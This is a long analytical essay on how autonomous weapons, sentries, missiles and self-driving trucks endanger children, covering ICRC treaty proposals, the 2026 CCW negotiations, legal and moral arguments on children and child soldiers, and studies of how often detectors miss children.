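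One argument against letting autonomous weapons target people is that they may fail to recognise someone who is surrendering or wounded. States disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder his rifle. A wounded man may lie unconscious, gesture wildly in pain or move towards the enemy's lines for help. The ICRC argues that an army that releases a swarm unable to recognise any of this may violate the rule against fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. Wood replies that a fighter has to signal his surrender clearly, but this is less convincing if armies disagree about the signal.

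The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes treaty wording that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The clause also covers any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" people, which would probably include a drone that homes in on a particular mobile phone. The drone senses only the phone's signal, which represents whoever is carrying the phone, and that may be the daughter of a fighter who lent it to her.

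The working paper warns that such weapons would spread beyond the battlefield. Police might use them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. A military sentry designed for a remote border could end up guarding a mine or a prison, where it would meet far more people its designers had not considered.

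A second clause would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. An object can be a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is a target by nature, while a hill may become one because of its location, a bridge because enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel because soldiers are sleeping there. The hotel stops being a target when the soldiers leave, but the warship usually remains one.

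### The bus that returned to civilian use

The ICRC illustrates the problem with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and returns to civilian use before the strike. Suppose an army requisitions the bus at nine in the morning to take troops to the front. While they are on board, this use makes the bus a military objective. At ten the enemy commander launches an autonomous weapon programmed with the bus's shape, colour and usual route. The soldiers get off at eleven, and the driver is taking pupils home from school when the weapon finds and strikes the bus at half past twelve.

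A better camera would not have saved the pupils, because the weapon recognised the vehicle that the commander had described. The information had been correct at ten but was wrong by noon, and nothing in the bus's appearance showed the change. A person watching the road might have seen the children get on. Under the ICRC's limit, the commander could not have set the weapon to attack a bus at all.

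The limit would also go further than the law on mines. Some anti-vehicle mines respond only to weight or movement, so a loaded school bus can set them off just as an armoured vehicle can. The Mine Ban Treaty permits these mines, but a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature would probably forbid them unless the army could keep civilian vehicles out of the area.

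The law permits an attack on an object that is military by nature only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Destroying a burnt-out tank at the edge of a village usually offers none. Children climb on such wrecks, and a weapon that recognises tanks by their outline could strike one while they play, because the wreck keeps its shape. The ICRC claims only that the risk to civilian objects is lower when the targets are military objectives by nature, and that claim is fair.

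The limit puts armies at a disadvantage and may also harm civilians. In Wood's example of the command centre, it would stop the commander from sending in the drone, even though the drone would kill fewer civilians than a bomb. The ICRC holds that the existing duty of precaution may require her to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if one is available. An army also cannot excuse failing to take a precaution by saying that its autonomous weapon made it impossible. If the only alternative is the bomb, however, the limit could lead to more civilian deaths. Its supporters have to argue that such cases are rarer than those in which a machine attacks the wrong person, and neither side has good figures.

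### Who remains at risk

The ICRC's clauses help most in the sentry case. Under them, an army could still use the robot to detect the child and alert a guard, but the robot could not fire at her on its own. A guard might still shoot her by mistake, though he would at least have the chance to look before firing.

The clauses do not directly protect her in the missile case. The tank triggers the strike, so the ban on weapons triggered by people does not apply, and a tank is military by nature. If she is standing beside it, she depends on the rules of proportionality and precaution, as she does today. The ICRC's further limit to places without civilians would help her, but neither of the two clauses it drafted in August 2026 includes that limit.

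Even that limit depends on what the commander knows. The road may be empty when she launches the missile and have a child on it ten minutes later. For the limit to work, her army has to keep people off the road with barriers or patrols while the missile searches, or make the search very short. Most states judged fences and monitoring insufficient for anti-personnel mines. These measures are more plausible for a missile that searches for 20 minutes than for a mine that lies in the ground for 20 years, but a small child can still slip past a barrier.

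The third view offers little guidance in the truck case, because the truck is not a weapon and an army could keep it away from people only by keeping it off most roads. Using separate supply routes or having a human drive through villages would reduce the danger. Elsewhere, the child's safety would still depend on the truck's sensors and brakes, and on whoever chose its speed.

### Objections to accurate machines

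The arguments so far concern mistakes and changing circumstances, and they would be weaker if machines became better than people at recognising civilians. Some philosophers and campaigners would still object to autonomous weapons that target people.

In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch argues that these weapons violate human dignity because a machine cannot understand the value of a human life or what it means to end one. When it selects a person from sensor readings, it treats him as a set of data points, and this is wrong even if he is a lawful target and dies no more painfully than he would from a rifle shot.

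Sparrow develops a similar idea in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in *War and Massacre* (1972) that hostility, even in war, must be directed at the other person as a person. A soldier who shoots at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing and could in principle justify the shot to him. Sparrow worries that an army that sends a machine to kill has abandoned even this minimal relationship and treats its enemies like vermin. He also thinks the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit.

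One objection is that artillery crews also kill people they never see. Sparrow's defender can reply that the gunners at least chose where the shell would land, whereas nobody chose the particular person an autonomous weapon kills. But a barrage on a wood also kills whoever happens to be there, and few people think this alone makes it disrespectful. Sparrow accepts that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. If armies used autonomous weapons for decades, soldiers might come to see death by one as they now see death by shellfire.

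In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins try to explain why a robot is different from a shell. They suggest that soldiers on opposing sides have a kind of contract, in which each gives up the right not to be attacked by the other and gains permission to attack in return. But a soldier gives up that right only to other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they are taking. He cannot pass his permission on to a robot, so an army that lets a robot choose whom to kill breaks the contract and wrongs even a lawful target.

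This argument explains why soldiers might resent a killer robot more than a long-range missile under human control, but it has two weaknesses. First, on Wood's account a robot is never an agent, so the commander has not passed her permission to anybody and is just using a complicated weapon. Second, the contract is hypothetical, since no soldier has negotiated its terms. Many soldiers might accept a different contract if robots on both sides meant fewer soldiers died.

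Other philosophers doubt that appeals to dignity can justify the ban that campaigners want. Dieter Birnbacher argued in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016) that these weapons do not threaten their victims' dignity more than other weapons with similar effects. Amanda Sharkey, who is more sympathetic to a ban, warned in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019) against relying on dignity alone. Their caution seems right, because the appeal to dignity expresses a widespread reaction without explaining why a lawful target is worse off when a machine selects him than when a bomb falls on him at night.

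These arguments are also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's distinction between people and objects. A missile that selects a tank kills the crew inside, and nobody chose those particular soldiers either. If letting a machine select fighters wrongs them, it is hard to see why being inside a tank should change that. The distinction is easier to defend as a practical rule, because machines can recognise tanks more reliably than fighters.

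### Whether these arguments protect bystanders

Skerker and his colleagues are concerned with fighters. A child has not given up any rights, so she is not a party to their contract. Shooting her wrongs her in the same way whether a sentry robot or a human guard does it. The contract argument therefore cannot explain why it would be especially bad for a machine to kill her.

A civilian might still benefit from a rule that exists for the sake of soldiers. A ban on machines that select fighters as targets would protect anyone a machine could mistake for a fighter, including a child carrying a stick. But that benefit depends on machines making such mistakes, so the argument again depends on how accurate they are.

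The dignity argument covers more cases because it applies to anyone a machine selects as a target, including the child at the fence. It does not obviously apply to the child beside the tank, because the missile did not select her and a missile aimed by a person could harm her in the same way.

One could extend the argument to the child by saying that respect for a bystander requires somebody to take her into account. A soldier who sees her can hold his fire at the last moment, and an army that replaces him with a machine may remove the only person who would have looked. This objection has some force, but on this account the child is owed care, which people can give or withhold whether or not the weapon is autonomous. A pilot who bombs through cloud cannot see her, while a commander using an autonomous missile may watch the road by drone, keep the missile's search short and maintain a link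 to it.

The objection from dignity is hardest to defend if the machine is safer. Suppose human guards at a hundred bases would mistakenly shoot four children in a year, and robots would shoot two. A person who rejects the robots on grounds of dignity has to accept two more deaths. She may reply that nobody has shown such figures to be realistic, and that armies with robots would guard more places and so meet more children. Those are good replies, but they concern risk rather than dignity. If robots would still kill fewer children after accounting for these points, it would be hard to justify the extra deaths to the parents by appealing to their children's dignity.

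If the concern is an unexpected child, the better argument for keeping autonomous weapons away from people is that machines and their users make mistakes about who is there. The moral objections better support a ban meant to protect soldiers.

### The elements adopted in September 2026

Armies will not adopt the ICRC's limits just because it recommends them, so its supporters have tried to write them into a treaty. The GGE on LAWS worked on the "elements of an instrument" for three years, with 30 days of formal meetings. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reports that all 128 parties to the convention agreed on the result on the night of 4 September 2026. The text was still not public two days later, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

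The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements for a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he listed a description of the weapons, prohibitions and other rules under the law of war, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. The ICRC had described the July draft as a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and called for testing in realistic and variable conditions.

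But on several points that matter to an unexpected child, the text had become weaker since December 2025:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Later development |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | The July 2026 draft had none either, and in November the ICRC was still asking for one, Anews reports |
| Permitted targets | States should restrict use to "military objects" | The July draft had dropped the restriction on targets, according to the ICRC |
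| Design and development | States must take the rules into account when designing and developing weapons | The final version no longer refers to either, Human Rights Watch reported |
| Weapons that only injure | Within the definition | Unclear, because the final definition that Sari quotes refers to loss of life |

The ICRC treats the December wording on targets as an earlier version of its own limit, but the December phrase "military objects" is looser than the ICRC's "military objectives by nature". A bus full of soldiers is arguably a military object while they are on board, so restoring the December wording would not be enough to protect the pupils who board it after the soldiers leave.

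Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It still regarded the agreed elements as a solid basis for negotiations. Türkiye accepted the elements on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

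The elements then went to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Many governments wanted the conference to open negotiations on a treaty. By August, over 70 states, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots urged the conference to allow one year for the negotiations.

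The convention operates by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts how Russia held up the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. After talks through Friday night, the conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or have some other legal status.

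Russia had argued in September that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. It sees human control as important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. A Russian commander could then count switching the sentry on as sufficient control, while another army could require a guard to approve every shot.

The United States and Israel also opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In an earlier working paper for the same talks, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), the United States argued that automation could help armed forces identify military targets and avoid civilians, so states should encourage such innovation rather than stigmatise or ban it. This argument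 resembles Arkin's hope and has the same gap, because a technology that could spare civilians may also endanger them if an army uses it carelessly.

Other major governments took positions between these camps. China told the September meeting that it supported developing rules for new technologies and wanted a mandate all parties could accept. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus and keep the work within the convention, where it could draw on legal, military and technical expertise. Austria argued that after ten years of discussion, another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disputes. It also feared that each state would develop its own interpretation of the law.

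Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are reasonable. Governments now have a date by which they should produce something, but any state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can still block them in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the consensus process, as campaigners and willing governments did with the 1997 mine ban after the 1996 protocol disappointed them. With 163 states in favour of negotiations, a separate treaty on autonomous weapons seems possible. Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join it, as they have not joined the mine ban. The treaty might still discourage manufacturers and make it harder for other armies to buy sentries that fire at people, but it would add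 no legal protection for a child near the weapons of a state that had not joined.

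## Are children owed more than other civilians?

The law on attacks protects a child because she is a civilian, just as it protects an adult civilian. It is less clear whether anyone owes her more because she is a child. The answer affects how heavily a commander should weigh her possible death when she is a bystander, and whether a soldier or a machine may fire at her if she joins in the fighting.

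### What the law adds for children

Children have extra rights in wartime, most of them about care, which the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières lists in its guide to humanitarian law. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, a besieging army must let through essential food and clothing for children under 15. An occupying power may not obstruct measures that give these children priority for food, medical care and protection from the effects of war. It also may not execute anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18.

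Article 77 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to treat children with "special respect", protect them from indecent assault and give them the care and aid they need. Article 38 of the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child commits states to respect the humanitarian law that applies to children. A 2005 ICRC study of customary law found that children's right to special respect and protection also applies in civil wars.

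The Convention on the Rights of the Child generally defines a child as a person under 18, but sets the minimum age for recruitment at 15, as Article 77 does. An optional protocol of 2000 raised the limit to 18 for conscription and for taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC explains that states may still accept younger volunteers, while armed groups may not recruit anyone under 18. The war crime of recruiting children or using them to fight still covers only those under 15.

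The rules on attacks do not mention age. The proportionality rule, as the lawyer Emanuela-Chiara Gillard describes it, covers civilians in general, with no separate wording for children. In *Targeting Child Soldiers* (2016), the legal scholar René Provost points out a related gap. Article 77 forbids armies to recruit young children and protects those an enemy captures, but it does not address the time in between, when they are fighting.

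### Reasons for giving children priority

Some lawyers think the special status of children should also affect attacks. Kudrin (2026), in *Counting Children in War*, argues that children's lives should weigh more in proportionality judgements and that the foundations for such a rule of customary law already exist. *Collateral Kids* goes further, arguing that humanitarian law, read as a whole, requires the extra weight. It adds that many militaries already tend to value children's lives more highly, partly because killing children angers their community, which damages the military effort.

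When an army spares children to avoid a backlash, its restraint is weak evidence of a legal duty. States create customary law by acting in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, and this army is acting for a different reason. It also loses that reason when nobody is likely to find out who died.

One moral argument for giving children more protection than other civilians is that they are innocent. A six-year-old has no responsibility for the war, while some adults voted for it or work in factories that supply it. But non-combatant immunity also protects adults who support the war, and a baker who opposed it from the start is as innocent as his daughter. Innocence therefore explains why nobody may target children, but not why they should count for more than the baker.

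A better reason to give children extra protection is that they depend on adults. An adult who hears drones can take shelter or leave town, but a four-year-old needs someone else to decide and to carry her. Médecins Sans Frontières makes the general point that children can't be protected by making them self-sufficient, as adults might be. Their dependence supports extra precautions, such as warnings early enough for families to move. It is also a reason to spare the adults who care for them, because a strike that kills a mother may leave four children with nobody to feed them.

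Children also have more life to lose. A girl who dies at six loses perhaps 70 years, and a man who dies at 75 loses perhaps ten. Many people find this a persuasive reason to give the younger of two patients a hospital's only available organ. But applying the same reasoning consistently to war would also rank adults by age, so a student would count for more than her teacher. Few people would want a commander to choose targets that way.

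The opposing principle is that every civilian has the same claim not to be killed. Giving children more weight gives adults relatively less, and the adults most likely to suffer are young men, whom soldiers may already suspect of being fighters. It could also reward an enemy who places rocket launchers beside a nursery, since each child there would make it harder to attack the launchers lawfully.

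### Two strikes compared

Suppose a commander can destroy an enemy rocket launcher equally well at dawn or at noon. Striking at dawn would probably kill five adults in a workshop, while striking at noon would probably kill two adults and two children in a house. Suppose also that destroying the launcher justifies civilian harm equivalent to five adult deaths, although the law provides no such figure.

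| How the commander counts | Dawn strike | Noon strike | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 5 | 4 | Both are proportionate, and noon does less harm. |
| Each child as two adults | 5 | 2 + (2 × 2) = 6 | Only dawn is proportionate. |
| By years lost, at 40 per adult and 70 per child | 200 | 80 + 140 = 220 | Only dawn is proportionate, since the limit is 200. |

If each child has a weight of *w*, the strikes are equally harmful when 2 + 2*w* = 5, so at any weight above 1.5, the strike that kills more people is the less harmful one. Anyone who gives children priority has to accept that sparing two children can justify killing three more adults, which is hard to defend to the families of the people in the workshop.

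Giving children extra weight is easier to defend when the only alternative is not to attack. In the missile case, if the missile turns away from the tank because a child is beside it, nobody else dies and the loss is military. If a designer of Arkin's ethical governor moved the death of one child from "low" to "medium" harm, the software would block a strike on a tank at the second-lowest level of importance.

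A more modest rule would count everyone equally and use age only to break ties. If two strikes would each kill three people, the commander would choose the one that spares the children. This rule never increases the number of deaths, and it reflects the common belief that a child's death is especially terrible.

### Why a blast is worse for a child

Even a commander who counts everyone equally must estimate who will die, and that estimate depends on age. Save the Children's *Spotlight on the impacts of explosive weapons with wide area effects* (2020) explains that a blast throws children's bodies harder and farther than adults'. Most children caught in a blast have several injuries, and they are more likely than adults to be hurt in the head and upper body. Burns tend to cover a larger share of a child's body, and a child has less blood to lose. Children's bones also bend more, which makes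 lasting deformities more likely.

Doctors have had to adapt their treatment, and in 2019 a partnership founded by the charity and Imperial College London published the first guide to treating children with severe blast injuries. The charity's paper, which advocates restrictions on explosive weapons in towns, supports the claim that a blast is worse for a child. A planner can't use it to estimate how much worse, because it gives no death rates for children and adults at the same distance from a blast.

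Suppose that at a certain distance a bomb has a 10% chance of killing each adult and a 20% chance of killing each child. The expected number of deaths would be one among ten adults at that distance and two among ten children. A commander who gives children no extra moral weight would therefore still count the strike near the children as twice as harmful. A targeting program that based its casualty estimates on adult bodies would underestimate the deaths among children and could approve a strike it should have blocked.

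### Child soldiers

The reasons for sparing children are hardest to apply when the child is armed. *Targeting and prosecuting ‘under-aged’ child soldiers in international armed conflicts* (Bosch, 2012) quotes a retired general's account of a patrol that found about 100 people hiding in a village chapel. Some 30 boys, aged nine to 14, opened fire on the patrol and the people it was protecting. On the other side of the village, more boys were shooting from behind a line of about 20 girls, some pregnant.

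Holding fire can also lead to children being harmed later. In Sierra Leone in 2000, the West Side Boys, a group made up mostly of armed children, captured British soldiers who had hesitated to shoot. Provost reports that a rescue two weeks later killed between 25 and 150 of the group.

On one view, whether soldiers may attack a person depends on that person's function, and age is irrelevant. The legal scholar Matthew Happold argued in *Child Soldiers in International Law* (2005) that children who fight may be "shot, shelled, bombed or bayoneted" like anyone else. Similarly, under the 2015 American manual on the law of war, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities does not depend on age. Bosch notes that no treaty rule prevents a child from being a combatant. She thinks most under-age recruits of armed groups legally remain civilians, but soldiers may still attack them while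 they take part in the fighting.

The main argument against special treatment for children who fight is that a bullet fired by a 12-year-old is as deadly as one fired by an adult. Some supporters of this view add that special treatment would encourage armed groups to recruit more children. Birhane, in *Targeting of Children in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, accepts this concern but replies that groups already recruit children and soldiers already hesitate to shoot them. The reply is only partly convincing, because a published rule that no robot will fire at a child could make recruiting children more attractive.

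Even if a person's role determines whether they can be targeted, belonging to an armed group is not enough to make a child a target. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it is likely to cause a certain level of harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. People whose continuing job in an armed group is combat remain targets between battles, but cooks and porters do not. Many children in armed groups cook, clean or fetch water, so Birhane wants clearer proof of a combat role for a child than for an adult.

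A programmer could easily misjudge when a child is a lawful target, because the law uses similar words for different purposes. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in hostilities. The court interpreted participation broadly, to hold recruiters responsible for more of what they make children do. Critics feared that this would make child couriers and cooks look like lawful targets. The ICRC holds that participation has a broader meaning in the ban on using children than in the rules on whom soldiers may attack. A weapon programmed with the broader meaning would endanger the children the ban is meant to protect.

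### The child-specific approach

Provost accepts that a child can be a lawful target but thinks soldiers should need stronger evidence before attacking one and should use milder means. His first proposal builds on the general rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. A target's youth should itself raise doubt about whether an attack is lawful. Clear facts can remove that doubt, but they may have to be stronger than for an adult. A child should also regain protection more easily. A uniformed man who runs from a battle may be regrouping, but soldiers should be readier to conclude that a fleeing boy has given up.

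There is also a statistical reason for this. Suppose a sentry's camera flags 90% of people who carry a rifle and mistakenly flags 5% of people who do not. If 20% of the men near a base are armed, a flagged man is armed about 82% of the time. If only 1% of the children are armed, a flagged child is armed about 15% of the time. The same flag is therefore a much weaker reason to treat the child as armed.

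Where most of a group's fighters are children, a child may be more likely than an adult to be a fighter. Presuming that children are civilians then has to be justified by what they are owed, not by how likely they are to be harmless.

The second proposal limits how soldiers may attack children. The law prohibits weapons and methods that cause unnecessary suffering. Provost notes that the original French term, *maux superflus*, can also mean unnecessary evils. He infers that soldiers may target a child only when nothing less harmful would achieve the same military result, so they must wound rather than kill, or capture rather than wound, when that would be enough.

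He applies this to two children. One, in civilian clothes, is running at government troops and firing an assault rifle. Soldiers may shoot him, since they probably have no other way to stop him. The other, a uniformed rebel, is asleep against a tree with his gun beside him when a drone spots him. To kill him, the army must show that it would gain a specific advantage and that it has no less harmful option. Under the traditional rules for combatants, it could kill him in his sleep, as it could an adult.

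Other lawyers doubt that the law goes this far. Michael Schmitt, for example, has argued that armies often prefer to capture enemy fighters but that no existing rule obliges them to. Birhane sides with Provost, citing a discussion in which retired American officers described soldiers taking extra risks to avoid using their usual methods against children. But nearly all the participants called this a moral obligation rather than a legal one. The child-specific approach is therefore best understood as a proposal to bring the law closer to what decent soldiers already do.

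### McMahan's argument for restraint

In *Child Soldiers* (2006), the philosopher Jeff McMahan considers whether soldiers should accept more danger in order to spare children who are fighting them. Under traditional just war theory they have no reason to, because everyone who poses a threat is a legitimate target. McMahan thinks this principle is wrong even outside war. A woman who fights back against a murderer poses a threat to him, but she has not lost her right to life. He argues that people become legitimate targets by being responsible for an unjust threat.

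McMahan imagines a villain who secretly drugs a man and makes him try to kill a woman. If she could save herself by killing either of them, almost everyone would say she should kill the villain, even though the drugged man is the one attacking her. McMahan concludes that the drugged man has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed.

Some child soldiers resemble the drugged man. McMahan describes an eight-year-old whom armed men force to kill his best friend in front of the village. They take him away and indoctrinate him, and at 11 or 12 they give him drugs and a gun and send him to fight. If he is not responsible for what he does, soldiers may kill him only to prevent something much worse, and they must accept greater risks to themselves to reduce the harm.

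McMahan thinks most child soldiers are partly responsible for their actions, because a 17-year-old is hardly less responsible than a 19-year-old, and even abused children may know that killing villagers is wrong. Their reduced responsibility still matters, because a goal that would justify killing a fully responsible fighter might not justify killing a child.

McMahan then raises an objection to his own view. Suppose someone takes a drug for fun, unexpectedly loses control and attacks a stranger. The attacker is only slightly to blame, but the stranger is not to blame at all, and if one of them must die, that small difference seems enough to settle that it should be the attacker. Likewise, justice may not require a soldier fighting for a just cause to die so that a child soldier can live. McMahan still believes the soldier has reason to show mercy, because these children have already suffered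 terrible wrongs and have "hardly had a chance at life".

He admits that he has no formula for such conflicts. His argument also applies only to soldiers whose cause is just, and both armies usually believe theirs is. A designer cannot build that distinction into a weapon that either side might use. But the case for mercy does not depend on whose cause is just, since a child recruited by either side has had little chance at life.

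### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, encountered this problem in Afghanistan, in 2004 according to Burt's *Book review* (2018). He tells the story in a Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team had climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border by night to watch for Taliban fighters, and at sunrise the men found they were badly hidden. A girl of five or six came out of the nearby village with a couple of goats and walked a long loop around them, looking at them. They heard a radio chirp and realised she was reporting their position. After she left, fighters arrived and there was a gunfight.

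The team later discussed what to do if it happened again, and considered catching the person and searching for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Yet Scharre believes that shooting her would have been lawful, since she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age for being a target. He says it would still have been wrong, because she did not know any better and others had pressed her into it. He concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

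That conclusion is too strong. The law permits soldiers to attack people who take a direct part in hostilities but does not require them to, so a machine that never fired at such people would comply. The girl would be in danger only if a designer turned the permission into an instruction and the machine had information about the radio. Scharre says in his talk that the team realised only later what she was doing, while according to Burt's summary they realised as she circled. Until then, they saw only a child with goats, and the rule on doubt protected her.

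Armies can also set rules that are stricter than the law. The US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the think tank CNAS (2023), requires people who use these weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement as well as the law of war. A commander could therefore forbid a robot to fire at anyone who looks like a child, whatever the child is doing. Provost's approach would also have protected the girl, because the team could have stopped and searched her instead of shooting.

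Scharre's team knew without a rule that they must not shoot the girl. Designers can write a rule for her case because Scharre has described it. But they may not foresee the next person whom it would be lawful but wrong to kill, such as an old man whom fighters have forced to carry a radio by threatening his grandchildren.

### Three rules a designer could adopt

The designer of the armed sentry has to choose how a person's age affects whether it fires. This choice makes little difference in the missile and truck cases, because nobody is aiming at the child.

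| Rule | The girl with the radio | A boy firing a rifle at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat children as civilians who keep their protection | The sentry holds its fire. | The sentry holds its fire and alerts the guards. |
| Presume that children are civilians unless clear facts show otherwise | The sentry holds its fire, because a guard can stop her. | The sentry may fire if nothing milder would work. |
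| Make no distinction by age | The sentry may fire if it detects the radio and its orders cover scouts. | The sentry may fire. |

A sentry that treats children and adults alike does not have to estimate anyone's age, which may be difficult. An army could still protect both the girl and the old man by forbidding the sentry to fire at anyone without a guard's approval. But if the sentry may fire on its own, treating everyone alike gives the girl no more protection than an adult spy.

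The presumption comes closest to Provost's view and probably to what a careful soldier would do. But rebutting it requires judgements about what a child is doing, why, and whether someone could stop him without killing him. A human guard can make them, at least when he has time. Leaving them to the autonomous sentry would mean relying on it where the law is least settled.

The strictest rule therefore seems best for a machine that fires without approval. It goes beyond the law, and it means an armed boy may kill a guard whom the robot could have saved. But the guards may still defend themselves, and they can apply the presumption that the robot cannot. The rule should protect anyone who might be under 18, rather than under 15, because the robot cannot verify age.

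## Can a machine tell that a child is there?

A rule against firing at anyone who might be under 18 protects a child only if the machine's sensors detect her. To make a decision about her from a camera image, the software may have to find a person in the image, estimate that person's age, judge whether she is taking part in the fighting, and recognise when a scene is so unlike its training data that its other results are unreliable.

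The truck needs little more than the first step, because it should brake for adults too. The missile has to detect a small figure beside a tank, but it has to estimate the person's age only if its designers weighted harm to children more heavily than harm to adults. A sentry that may fire without approval needs all four steps. Most of the evidence comes from city streets and searches for missing people, so it shows how well the software works only where nobody is shooting, hiding or trying to fool it.

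### Finding a person on the road

A detector is usually a neural network trained on thousands of images in which people drew a box around each pedestrian. For a new image, it produces its own boxes, each with a confidence score, and discards any that score below a set threshold. Researchers typically count a pedestrian as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the hand-drawn one is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses.

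Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street images from Europe and the United States. Two people labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children, and only 591 were children. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults:

| Test | Children missed | Adults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight detectors | 43.9% | 23.8% |
| The same average by day | 41.3% | 18.8% |
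| The same average at night | 63.2% | 37.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, the detector that missed the fewest children | 26.1% | 5.2% |

Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, while the average detector missed children less than twice as often as adults. Better detection therefore helped adults more than children. The night-time figures are less certain because the dataset recorded entirely at night contained only 68 children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that detectors did clearly worse on children. The models in both audits are old, and newer ones probably miss fewer people of all ages.

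Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they are small. A person's height in an image, in pixels, is roughly

h = fH/d

where H is the person's real height, d is the distance from the camera and f depends on the lens and sensor. A child one metre tall at 60 metres therefore looks as small as an adult of 1.7 metres at 102 metres. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of thermal road images, calculates that a child of about one metre is only 12 to 23 pixels tall, depending on the sensor, at the distance that matters for emergency braking. The 2023 audit left out everyone shorter than 50 pixels and anyone substantially hidden, so its miss rates are for fairly easy cases.

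Posture and cover also affect detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people who were seen from the side, had straight arms or had their legs together, as people usually do when standing still. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head did. One detector, ALFNet, missed people about 30 percentage points more often when an ankle or knee was hidden. A wall that covers only a man's shins can hide most of a toddler, and children who run across a road are usually side-on to the traffic.

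Developers often cannot check how well their software detects children, because the data do not label which people are children. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) reports that widely used road-video datasets do not label children or wheelchair users, and it identifies only one public dataset that does.

These miss rates are for single images, while a truck's camera takes many each second. Misses in consecutive images are rarely independent, because whatever hides a child in one image, such as a wall, dim light or a crouching posture, usually still hides her in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed her in 43.9% of images would miss her in five in a row only 1.6% of the time.

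### Finding a person from the air

People look even smaller from a drone. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), most of the people in VisDrone, a standard set of drone images, measure between 2 and 32 pixels.

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) tested detectors for small search drones. A standard detector found 54.5% of people in thermal images, with about one false alarm every seven images. The researchers' own much smaller network, designed for a drone's onboard computer, found 10.4%. They also filmed volunteers in colour from up to 117 metres. At that height, the standard detector ranked a walking person among its 16 most likely candidates in up to 92% of images. When a person in earth-coloured clothes stayed still, the detectors ranked them that highly in 0 to 7.5% of images. A child hiding from aircraft would probably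 also stay still.

Test scores can also be a poor guide to real operations. Venkat and Anjali describe a detector that found 84% of people in a standard set of mountain images. When Manzini and Murphy ran it on 18,759 images from the search for a missing hiker, it produced no useful lead. It missed members of the search party and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

Weather and darkness make detection harder still. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, a preprint by two high-school students, added simulated smoke, dust and darkness to two sets of search-and-rescue images. They then ran three detectors on each set, with thresholds they had fixed on clear images:

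| Condition | People found |
|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–89% |
| Glare from water | 61–68% |
| Heavy smoke | 15–41% |
| Heavy dust | 5–16% |
| Low light, like a dim dusk | 0% |

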